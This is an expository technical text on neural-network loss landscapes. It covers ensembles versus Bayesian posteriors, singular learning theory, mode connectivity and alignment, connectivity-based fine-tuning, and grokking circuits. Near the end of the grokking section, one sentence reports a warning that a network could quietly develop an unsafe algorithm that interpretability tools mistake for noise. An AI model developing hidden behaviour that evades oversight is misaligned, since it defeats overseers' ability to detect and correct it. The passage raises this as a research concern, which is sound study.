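### Whether an ensemble already samples the plausible solutions

Arguably, retraining from new seeds is enough, and no further search for explanations is needed. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different seeds, usually with their predictions averaged. If the data allow several good explanations, one might expect the networks to find each in proportion to its plausibility.

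Bayesian statistics gives "plausibility" a definition. One begins with a prior distribution p(w) over the parameters and updates it with the data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The resulting posterior distribution assigns high probability to parameter settings that fit the data well and were not too unlikely beforehand. An ensemble sampled from the posterior would contain each explanation roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

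In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers trained from different seeds with variants generated around a single trained network, for example by stepping in random directions or by sampling from a distribution fitted to the last stages of training. The variants made predictions similar to the original network's, even when their weights were far from its weights. Retraining reached functions that sampling around one solution missed, giving a better combination of accuracy and disagreement, and this advantage grew with harder data sets and more powerful networks.

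Fort and colleagues compared predicted labels but did not test which features the networks used, so some of the disagreement between networks may be noise on ambiguous photographs. They also found that the weight vectors of independent runs are nearly orthogonal, but this adds little evidence because random high-dimensional vectors almost always are.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, compared ensembles directly with the posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over the landscape and, given enough time, produces samples from the posterior. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. They ran three separate chains of samples and compared the averaged predictions with those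 of an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks.

| Comparison | Same predicted class, ordinary images | Same predicted class, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain and the other two | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| 50-network ensemble and HMC | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Single ordinary network and HMC | 85.5% | 72.0% |

The ensemble was much closer to HMC than a single network was. On ordinary images, its agreement with HMC came within 2.5 points of the agreement between HMC chains, but on corrupted images the gap was 6.7 points. Corruption changes images in ways the training data doesn't cover, so competing explanations are more likely to give different predictions for them.

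Even if the ensemble's averaged predictions closely matched HMC's, the ensemble could still be missing an explanation. Leaving out an explanation with a posterior probability of 1% would change the averaged class probabilities by at most about one percentage point in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). The average total variation between the ensemble and HMC on ordinary images was 0.115, more than ten times as large. The HMC reference could also be incomplete, because no test can guarantee that the chains have found every region with substantial probability, as Izmailov and colleagues note.

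Perfect posterior sampling would still be a poor way to find improbable explanations. If each run finds a given explanation with probability *p*, the chance of finding it at least once in *k* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 95% chance of finding an explanation at least once takes 29 runs if each run has a 10% chance of reaching it, 299 runs if that chance is 1%, and about 30,000 runs if it is 0.01%. Ensembles for averaging are much smaller. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives five networks as a common size, with diminishing returns beyond that. Five runs have only about a 5% chance of including an explanation that each run has a 1% chance of reaching.

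The explanation someone needs may be improbable under the posterior, which measures plausibility given the training data and the prior. If every cow in the training data stands in a pasture, the data give no reason to prefer shape to background as a way to recognise cows, and the prior may favour background.

### Learning speed

One reason for repeated solutions is that gradient descent learns some features faster than others. Suppose the shape feature in the cow and camel example has three times its former size, so that it equals +3 for a cow and −3 for a camel. With *s* still standing for the original ±1, the model and its loss on the training photographs become

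f = 3w₁s + w₂t, with L = (1 − 3w₁ − w₂)²

The slope is −6(1 − 3w₁ − w₂) for w₁ and −2(1 − 3w₁ − w₂) for w₂, so each step changes w₁ three times as much as w₂. Starting from (0, 0), the weights grow in the ratio 3 to 1 until they reach (0.3, 0.1), where 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Shape then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and background supplies 0.1.

The weight on shape grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight has three times the effect on the output, so shape's contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. Once the combined output matches the labels, the error is zero and both weights stop changing, before the slower feature has contributed much.

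The point (0.3, 0.1) is also the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The sum is ten times as large at (0, 1), the fit that uses only the background. Gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm fit, as D'Amour and colleagues note for a related model.

This example also shows why different seeds lead to different results on some tasks and not on others. The initial weights are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In the original model, with features of equal size, the output for a cow on sand after training is the initial difference between the two weights. It is positive for half the seeds, which predict a cow, and negative for the other half, which predict a camel. After the rescaling, the output for the same photograph averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so only about one seed in 80,000 would predict a camel.

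Multiplying parameters together strengthens the preference for the larger feature. In the curved version of the model, each feature's weight is the square of a parameter. With shape three times as large, the output is 3u₁²s + u₂²t. Each small training step multiplies each parameter by a factor that depends on the size of its feature, so u₁ grows exponentially at three times the rate of u₂. If both parameters start at 0.1, shape eventually supplies about 97% of the output. If both start at 0.01, they grow for longer and shape supplies 99.85%. Networks with several layers also multiply weights together, which makes it less surprising that some of them ignore a feature entirely.

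Shah and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their data had one linear feature and one 3-slab feature, each sufficient to determine the label. In a 3-slab feature, one class occupies the middle band and the other occupies both outer bands. After a bounded number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature had grown large and those on the slab feature had barely moved from their initial values. High and low values of the slab feature indicate the same class, so it has no overall upward or downward trend that could drive its weights in the first steps.

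### Volume and the free energy

A second reason is that some solutions occupy more of the parameter space. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this affects the posterior for models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. Consider one low-loss region, with lowest loss L, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the settings in that region whose loss is within ε of L. For small ε, leaving out logarithmic factors,

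V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient of the region, and c is a constant. A larger λ means the set of good settings shrinks faster as we require a better fit.

In the first cow and camel model, the loss is the square of the distance from the valley floor, up to a constant factor. Settings with a loss below ε therefore form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. An isolated bowl-shaped minimum with *d* parameters has λ = d/2, because the range of acceptable values shrinks like √ε in every direction. Each parameter that needs a precise value thus adds 1/2, and a parameter that can vary freely adds nothing. Directions in which the loss rises more slowly than the square of the distance add less than 1/2, so counting the zero eigenvalues of the Hessian is not always enough to find λ.

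To turn volumes into posterior probabilities, let L be the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct label. With *n* training examples, the posterior weights each setting by e raised to the power −nL(w), times the prior. A setting loses most of this weight once its loss exceeds the lowest loss by much more than 1/n. The total weight of the region is therefore about e^(−nL) V(1/n), or c e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

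F ≈ nL + λ log n

This expression omits terms that grow more slowly than log n. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy dominates.

Suppose two explanations have the same loss, but the second has a λ that is higher by 1, for instance because it needs precise values for two more parameters. The first then has a free energy lower by log n, so the odds in its favour are about n to 1. The parameter ranges give the same result. If n = 10,000, each of the two extra parameters must lie within a range of about 1/√n = 0.01, and 0.01 × 0.01 = 1/10,000. The exact odds also depend on the omitted constants, which include the number of permuted copies of each solution.

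Loss can outweigh volume as the data set grows. Suppose the second explanation, still with the higher λ, has a loss lower by 0.001. With 1,000 examples, the first is about 370 times as likely as the second. With 10,000, the second is about twice as likely as the first, and with 100,000 the first has practically no chance. But if both explanations fit equally well, more data of the same kind only increases the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ.

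A rule that needs few hidden units leaves more weights free, so a simple rule will often have a lower λ than a complex one. The same solution may then both occupy more volume and be learned faster, and retraining alone cannot show which of these makes it recur. When Fan and colleagues trained on 1% of MNIST, training never reached the small-volume minima, which is consistent with volume being the cause.

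### Where gradient descent departs from Bayesian sampling

The free energy describes how often an ideal Bayesian sampler would visit each region. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training with small batches, starts at one point and stops after a limited number of steps. It may stay in the first good region it reaches, even if another has a lower free energy.

The rescaled cow and camel model shows how large the difference can be. If the prior gives both weights a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the posterior over perfect fits puts about a third of its probability on models that classify a cow on sand as a camel. Gradient descent from initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches such a model about once in 80,000 runs. If the initial weights are drawn from the prior, gradient descent gives exactly the posterior proportions in this linear model. Small initial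 weights, which are usual in practice, can therefore make an alternative look much rarer than it is under the posterior. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes a related method for larger networks, "anchored" ensembles, in which a penalty pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior so that the ensemble approximates the posterior.

Volume is an unlikely explanation for why networks learned Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature. A model that uses only this feature can do no better than chance on 10% of the examples, which adds at least 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to its average loss. With 40,000 training examples, this raises nL by about 2,800. Since log n is 10.6, λ would have to be lower by about 260 to make up for this. The trained networks reduced their loss by memorising many of the noisy examples, but memorising requires precise values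 for many more weights and so raises λ. Learning speed is a more likely explanation, because the networks learned the linear feature first and then had only the noisy examples left to fit.

Recent work gives further reasons not to treat the frequency of a solution among seeds as its posterior probability. In the 2026 experiments by Apicella and colleagues, the amount of disagreement between retrained models depended on which random choice varied. The posterior depends on the data, the prior and the model, but not on the order in which training presents the examples. If an ensemble that varies only this order and one that varies only the initial weights differ in spread, they can't both be faithful samples from the posterior.

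Good performance also doesn't show that an ensemble samples the posterior faithfully. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks, in which each member also represents the uncertainty around its own solution. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones generally did as well or better on data like the training data. Izmailov and colleagues found that the ordinary ensemble was right 77.0% of the time on corrupted images and HMC only 70.9%, although HMC approximates the posterior more closely. These results favour ordinary ensembles as predictors but don't show which explanations the ensembles miss.

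Shah and colleagues tried to start training closer to the desired solution by first training a network on data that contained only complex 7-slab features. They then replaced one feature that the network did not use with a simple linear one and continued training. The network came to rely on the linear feature as well as the complex ones. When they mixed the pretrained weights with at least an equal share of random ones before continuing, the final network used the linear feature alone. Removing the linear feature from the training data reliably produced a network based on the complex features.

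## Testing whether two solutions lie in separate basins

Suppose retraining produces two networks, A and B, with the same architecture and equally low loss, that use different features. They are commonly pictured as separated by a ridge of higher loss. To test for a ridge, one first measures the loss along the straight line between their weights. If the loss rises, one reorders the hidden units of B to match those of A and measures again. If it still rises, one trains a curved path between them to keep the loss low. Often a curve avoids the ridge that the straight line crosses.

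### Measuring the loss along a straight line

Let w_A and w_B be the two networks' full lists of parameters. The points on the line between them are

w(t) = (1 − t) w_A + t w_B, with t from 0 to 1

Each value of t gives a complete network whose loss can be computed. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) used 25 evenly spaced values. Some networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using averages stored during training. Those averages don't fit the interpolated networks, so they have to be recomputed.

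The barrier height is the largest rise above the level expected from the two ends. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define it as

B(w_A, w_B) = max over t of [ L(w(t)) − (1 − t) L(w_A) − t L(w_B) ]

Two networks are linearly mode connected if their losses are similar and the barrier B is about zero. Some researchers subtract the average of the two end losses instead, which gives the same result when those losses are equal. But if the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at one end to 0.3 at the other, this method gives a barrier of 0.1 even though the path has no hump.

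The loss can also dip below both ends before it rises, and then B understates the climb. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, therefore use the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

CG(w_A, w_B) = max over a and b of B(w(a), w(b))

Most published barriers are measured on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The training loss is the right measure for questions about the training landscape itself.

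### Aligning the hidden units

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a high barrier between them, because their units are in a different order. Take a network of two ReLU units that has learned to output |x|:

f(x) = ReLU(v₁x) + ReLU(v₂x)

The settings (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both compute |x|. Their midpoint is (0, 0), where the output is zero for every input. If we swap the second network's units before interpolating, the two networks are identical and there is no barrier between them.

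Larger networks have too many orderings to try them all, but Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2022) describes practical methods for finding a good one. Weight matching reorders the units in one layer of B so that their incoming and outgoing weights resemble A's as closely as possible, then moves on to the next layer and repeats until the ordering stops changing. Activation matching runs the same inputs through both networks and pairs the units that respond most alike. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is NP-hard, so the ordering these methods find may not be the best.

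Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that networks trained from different starting points are linearly mode connected once their units are suitably reordered. Training would then lead to a single basin, apart from the numbering of the units. According to Kiss and colleagues, Git Re-Basin confirmed this only for networks with layer normalisation (a related rescaling step) and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation. But when Kiss and colleagues aligned pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers, the barriers stayed large at both standard and double width.

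In wide networks, the alignment finds a real correspondence. At 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards the same partner without alignment lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made no difference.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have further symmetries. Their layers read from and write to a shared vector, the residual stream. We can rotate this vector without changing the output if we adjust every weight matrix that reads or writes it. Inside each attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, we can also insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between two weight matrices that are multiplied together, again without changing the output. Theus and colleagues found that permutations alone left barriers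 in transformers, so they added the rotation. They then trained the alignment to lower the loss near the middle of the line while each end kept computing its original function.

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended this to published models with up to seven billion parameters. They used more of the symmetries and transformed both models instead of one.

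| Pair of networks | Source | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 6.9 billion parameters | Li and Shen | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo language models, 7 billion parameters | Li and Shen | 8.10 | 1.53 |

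These results fit the pattern that *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes, in which linear connectivity typically fails for raw weights but often appears once symmetries are taken into account. Factors other than size also affect the barrier, which is more than eight times as high between the OLMo models as between Pythia models of similar size.

The Pythia figure of 0.18 is also misleadingly low. Perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average loss, is about 13 for both original models. Along the path between them, it falls to 9.7 and 9.8 a tenth of the way in from each end, then rises to 15.7 in the middle. The barrier is 0.48 if measured from those two low points. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText and measured the barrier on the same text collection, so the interpolated models have probably adapted to that text. They do much worse than the original models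 on other tasks. For a pair of one-billion-parameter Pythia models, the original scored 83.9% on a set of science questions and the interpolated model scored 64.4%.

A barrier that remains after alignment may only mean that the search missed a better alignment. For one pair of Pythia models with 160 million parameters, weight matching left a barrier of 6.04. Training the alignment of one model reduced it to 0.27, and training the alignments of both reduced it to 0.18. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models adds no straight paths beyond those available from transforming one, so the last improvement came entirely from easier optimisation. Every measured barrier is therefore an upper bound on the barrier under the best alignment.

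### Training a curved path

If the line still crosses a barrier, the next step is to try a path that bends. A quadratic curve from w_A to w_B has one adjustable point, *m*, which pulls the curve towards itself:

γ(t) = (1 − t)² w_A + 2t(1 − t) m + t² w_B

We can start with *m* at the midpoint of the line, which makes the curve straight. At each training step we pick a random t and a batch of examples, compute the loss of the network γ(t), and move *m* a small step against its gradient, which is 2t(1 − t) times the ordinary gradient at γ(t). The two ends stay fixed. After training, we measure the loss at closely spaced values of t.

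In the curved cow and camel model, the straight line from the shape model (1, 0) to the background model (0, 1) has a barrier of 0.25. With *m* at (0.92, 0.92), the loss along the curve never exceeds 0.0004.

Two groups found such paths between trained networks in 2018. Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained curves in the way just described. Draxler and colleagues started with a straight line and repeatedly bent it to lower the loss at points along it. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) sums up their findings as showing that a path of roughly constant loss can connect any two local minima, though the evidence was experimental and strictly covers only the pairs they tried. Benton, Maddox and colleagues, in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), found multi-dimensional regions of low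 loss that connect many independently trained networks.

Tian and colleagues build a path in small steps instead of fitting one curve. They move a layer's weights slightly towards the destination, rescale them to their original spread, train briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeat. Rescaling is needed because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 0.71 times as long as either, and in a deep network this shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Some of the barrier on a straight line may therefore come from weights that are too small, rather than from differences in the features the networks use.

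Tian and colleagues found low-loss paths between independently trained networks of three designs, including ResNet18 and a small transformer. For ResNet18, their method worked only when they moved the layers in a carefully chosen order. They conclude that the whole low-loss space is connected. But their paths start and end at networks reached by training, so the result doesn't rule out isolated minima that training never finds.

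### Connecting models that use different features

Networks trained in the same way on the same data may well rely on the same features because of simplicity bias. We would then learn little about different explanations from low-loss curves between them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) therefore built pairs of networks known to rely on different features.

They call two models mechanistically similar if both are invariant to the same interventions on the independent variables behind each image, such as shape and background. A model is invariant to interventions on a variable if giving that variable random values does not raise the model's average loss. The shape and background models are therefore mechanistically dissimilar.

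In their main experiment, Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the class. They trained one network on images with boxes and another on images without. Moving the boxes at random sharply lowered the first network's accuracy but didn't affect the second's. The second network ignores the boxes, so it classifies the original boxed images well, as the first does. Both networks are therefore low points in the loss landscape for boxed images.

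Loss stayed low along quadratic curves between the two networks, but straight lines between them crossed a barrier, even after activation matching. Lubana and colleagues found similar results with a second architecture and two other data sets.

The curves kept their accuracy only on the kind of data used to train them. Accuracy fell on images where the box had moved, and on images where the box stayed in place but the photograph behind it changed. Similarly, the error for a cow on sand rises along the zero-loss circle from the shape model to the background model.

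The network that ignored the boxes was trained on images without them. The experiment therefore shows that a curve can join the two solutions, but not that retraining on boxed images would reach the one that ignores the boxes.

### Using a barrier to change what a model relies on

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two solutions, even after allowing for symmetries, the solutions are mechanistically dissimilar. They tested this by fine-tuning the box-reliant networks on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks generally stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated them from the original and they stopped using the box.

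A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, when every image in the original training data had a box. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so they could classify images without boxes only by changing their method.

These results led them to a method that creates a barrier on purpose, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_invariance / K

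L_clean is the ordinary loss on a small set of images without the spurious feature. L_barrier is the average of |1 − L(w(t))| on the original training images, where w(t) is a random point on the line between the new weights and the old ones. Minimising it pushes the loss on that line towards 1. For each of the K classes, L_invariance penalises the squared distance between the last hidden layer's average activity on images with the feature and its average activity on images without it.

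The table shows results for networks fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. In the last column, the box still indicates the original class but the photograph behind it is random, so high accuracy means the network follows the box. A network that ignores the box would score at chance, which is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on CIFAR-100.

| Original training data | Fine-tuning method | Box removed | Box randomised | Photograph randomised |
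|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, box in 60% of images | Ordinary | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| | Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10, box in 90% | Ordinary | 67.2% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| | Connectivity-based | 67.9% | 68.1% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100, box in 90% | Ordinary | 25.2% | 9.8% | 57.9% |
| | Connectivity-based | 28.5% | 23.2% | 46.0% |

On CIFAR-10, connectivity-based fine-tuning almost eliminated the networks' reliance on the box, with little or no loss of accuracy. Two published alternatives, which begin by retraining only the last layer, reached at most 36% accuracy with randomised boxes when 60% of the training images had boxes. Connectivity-based fine-tuning was much less successful on CIFAR-100, where the network trained with boxes in 90% of images still followed the box 46% of the time.

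Lubana and colleagues also tested the method with each of the two added terms removed in turn. With boxes in 70% of CIFAR-100 images, the network followed the box 21% of the time under the full method and 89% without the barrier term. Without the invariance term, the barrier could lead to another bad solution. In a data set that paired each CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of clothing that indicated its class, one network trained this way scored 75% without the clothing and 28% with it, because it had learned to predict against the clothing. The barrier pushed the network away from its old solution, but the method still needed clean data to select a useful new one.

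### Text classifiers in separate clusters

Juneja and colleagues found barriers between BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, changing only the seed. The models' accuracy on HANS varied widely, and Juneja and colleagues interpolated between the five best and five worst models on the HANS word-overlap pairs. They compared the weights without reordering the hidden units, which should still largely correspond because every model started from the same pretrained weights.

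The best models were well connected to one another, and so were the worst, but lines between the two groups often crossed a barrier. This barrier was visible in the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, even though accuracy on those pairs barely distinguished the groups.

Grouping the models by convexity gap gave two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster took account of sentence structure, but tended to wrongly accept any hypothesis that was a complete phrase of the first sentence. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the word-overlap pairs much better than sharpness (how steeply the loss rises around a solution). Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters among models trained to recognise duplicate questions, where membership predicted how well a model handled rearranged words.

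More training did not bring the clusters together. Among the duplicate-question models, some that relied on word overlap and lay near the edge of their cluster drifted towards the better cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Someone repeating a fine-tuning run might therefore be able to tell early which kind of solution it will reach.

The clusters are not sharply separated, and models near the boundary behave somewhat like those on the other side. The loss can also rise in the middle of the triangle formed by three models from the same cluster. Clustering models by the distance between their weights gave similar results to clustering them by the convexity gap, so measuring the barrier may add little information beyond the distance for runs that share a pretrained start. This would not hold for networks trained from scratch, where reordering the units alone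 can make the distance large.

### Whether the connection is proved or only observed

Lubana and colleagues also present a proof that, in a sufficiently overparameterised network, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, including mechanistically dissimilar ones. They rely mainly on a theorem by Şimşek and colleagues that requires only one extra unit per layer, and they argue that the data distribution plays no role in it.

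A commenter on the online essay *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* objected that this theorem assumes a unique solution, apart from the order of the units. If only one function fits the data, there are no dissimilar solutions to connect. The objection looks right, because the theorem connects all perfect fits only when the training data cover the whole input space.

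Lubana and colleagues also cite a 2019 theorem by Nguyen. The commenter concluded that it proves the claim only for networks with a layer of at least two hidden units per training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so that layer would need at least 100,000 units. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* calls Nguyen's assumptions "very mild", which is hard to accept for networks of ordinary width.

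A simple construction shows why spare width helps. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and solutions A and B each need only half of its units. Start with A in the first half and outgoing weights of zero in the second, where we can set the incoming weights to B's without changing the output. Next, we gradually reduce A's outgoing weights while increasing B's, so that the output is

(1 − t) f_A(x) + t f_B(x)

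Both functions equal the label on every training example, so their mixture does too, and the squared error stays at zero from A to B. The two functions can differ arbitrarily on other inputs. The argument fails if each solution needs most of the network's units, which may be the case in trained networks of ordinary size. For such networks, the evidence for low-loss curves between dissimilar solutions is experimental and covers only the pairs that researchers have tried.

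### What a barrier says about explanations

A barrier is evidence of different mechanisms only if the alignment is good, and even then it isn't proof. In support of their conjecture, Lubana and colleagues prove that, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, two models relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected. This means that certain differences in mechanism produce barriers, but it doesn't follow that every barrier comes from such a difference.

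Another problem is that their definition of similarity depends only on whether a model uses a feature, not on how much. In the curved cow and camel model, suppose one solution has a weight of 0.99 on shape and 0.01 on background, and another has the reverse. Both solutions use both features, so neither is invariant to any intervention, and they count as mechanistically similar. Yet the barrier between them is 0.16, and no symmetry of the model removes it. Judging whether they explain the data in the same way would require comparing the size of each feature's effect.

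The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence. In the first cow and camel model, a straight line of zero loss connects the shape and background solutions. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases and expect them when the competing features are about equally complex. Shah and colleagues found that new seeds are also most likely to produce different explanations when features are similarly complex. The straight-line test may therefore miss differences where retraining is most likely to reveal them. Only testing the models on changed inputs can show whether they use the same features.

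For trained networks of ordinary design, calling two minima "separate" usually means that the loss rises along the straight line between them, even under the best alignment anyone has found. Low-loss curves still connect many of these pairs. Some minima have no low-loss path between them at all, as in the small recurrent networks of Turner and colleagues, but failing to find a curve in a large network does not show that none exists.

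Training a curve between two solutions requires already having both, so this method cannot find a new one. The curves do suggest that a search for another solution need not always cross a region of high loss, and later experiments have found solutions with different mechanisms within one connected region of low loss.

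## Checking whether one network already contains several explanations

The main objection to treating each minimum as one explanation is that a single set of weights can contain several rules at once. In the cow and camel model, the weights (0.5, 0.5) combine a shape rule and a background rule equally. At (0.1, 0.9) the shape rule is still present, but the output for a cow on sand is −0.8, so the model predicts the same classes as a pure background model. Moving along the zero-loss valley from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), accuracy on cows on sand jumps from 0 to 100% as w₁ passes 0.5.

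A network may already contain the wanted rule but give it too little weight, which is worth checking before searching for another minimum.

### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside a network before the jump. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

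A network can get the training pairs right by memorising them or by learning to add. The finished network adds by treating numbers as angles. It turns *a* and *b* into sines and cosines of the angles wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113, combines these into the sine and cosine of wₖ(a + b), and gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

in which αₖ is the strength of frequency *k*. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is correct, while for wrong answers the waves partly cancel. The network used five frequencies. Removing any of them from the output greatly increased the loss, whereas removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

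Nanda and colleagues then computed two measures over the course of training. Restricted loss uses only the part of the output at the five frequencies, so it measures how well the general rule would do alone. Excluded loss uses the rest of the output, and they computed it on the training pairs, where memorisation works. A memorised table should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five of them should hardly affect it.

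| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one rule. During the second phase, the network began to rely on the general circuit even for pairs it had memorised, which is why excluded loss rose. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat for these 8,000 epochs, even though the network was changing. Test accuracy improved only when weight decay removed the memorising parts, which had been interfering with the network's answers to new pairs.

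The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one explanation, in which the two circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising.

Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies of the finished network to compute either measure. Someone who has a half-trained network and doesn't know what rule it will learn can't use these measures, so failing to notice a second rule is weak evidence that there isn't one.

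### Whether a basin corresponds to an algorithm

In *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, Samin argues that a grokking network builds its memorising and general circuits at the same time, while the visible shape of the landscape reflects only the circuit that currently has the most influence on the loss. On this reading, the experiment refutes the common view that the network first reaches the bottom of a memorising basin, then wanders along it until it happens on a path to the general algorithm. Samin suggests imagining two basins, one per algorithm, added together. In a space with many dimensions, gradient descent can go down both at once.

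Two details of this argument need correcting. First, Samin says the general circuit forms from about the start of training, but Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not use the five frequencies during the first 1,400 epochs, though this is still well before test accuracy jumps. Second, a network adds up the outputs of its circuits, not their losses. As in the cow and camel model, a network that already fits the labels has almost no error left to train a second rule, which would explain why grokking needs weight decay. The general circuit can produce the same answers with smaller weights, so shrinking the weights favours it after the training error has almost gone.

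A commenter on the essay replied that a network can't be in two basins at once. The commenter defined a basin strictly: all its parameter settings must implement the same algorithm with the same intermediate representations, and internal symmetries must be able to turn one setting into another. Under this definition, a network enters a different basin each time it gains or loses an elementary piece of circuitry. It would pass through dozens of basins or more before grokking finishes, and every mixture of memorising and adding would be a separate basin.

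Under Samin's definition, a basin is a visible dip in the loss, so one basin may contain many algorithms, and counting basins is not a way to count explanations. The strict definition guarantees one algorithm per basin, but it separates basins that have no rise in loss between them. In the cow and camel model, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.49) would lie in different basins, and a search for "another basin" would succeed with any small step along the valley. The loss alone would also not be enough to find the edges of such a basin, because that requires knowing the algorithm first.

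The disagreement is mostly about words. Both sides accept the three phases and agree that the second circuit forms gradually. The remaining factual question is whether a circuit grows smoothly or in many small steps. Another commenter pointed to the curve of excluded loss as evidence against dozens of separate basins, but a smooth overall curve could hide many small changes.

Neither side's evidence shows two rules sharing a minimum of the full training objective. During circuit formation the training loss was flat, but the sum of squared weights was falling, so the full objective, which includes weight decay, was still decreasing. Samin was unsure whether the result extends to large language models, which have far fewer parameters relative to their data. If it does, Samin warns, a network with an apparently safe algorithm could be slowly developing a different one that researchers using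 interpretability tools mistake for noise.

### Clock and pizza networks

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found several circuits working in parallel in trained networks. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two methods of doing this addition. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The "clock" method adds the two angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two inputs together. The "pizza" method averages the two points and works out the answer from the midpoint's position inside the circle.

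With 12 numbers spaced around a circle at 30° intervals, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both give 1. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15° and the midpoint of 6 and 7 at 195°, so both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ, and ReLU units can easily compute an absolute value.

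The midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 away. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, it is exactly at the centre and carries no information about the sum. The score of an answer *c* under each method reflects this:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. In one such network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

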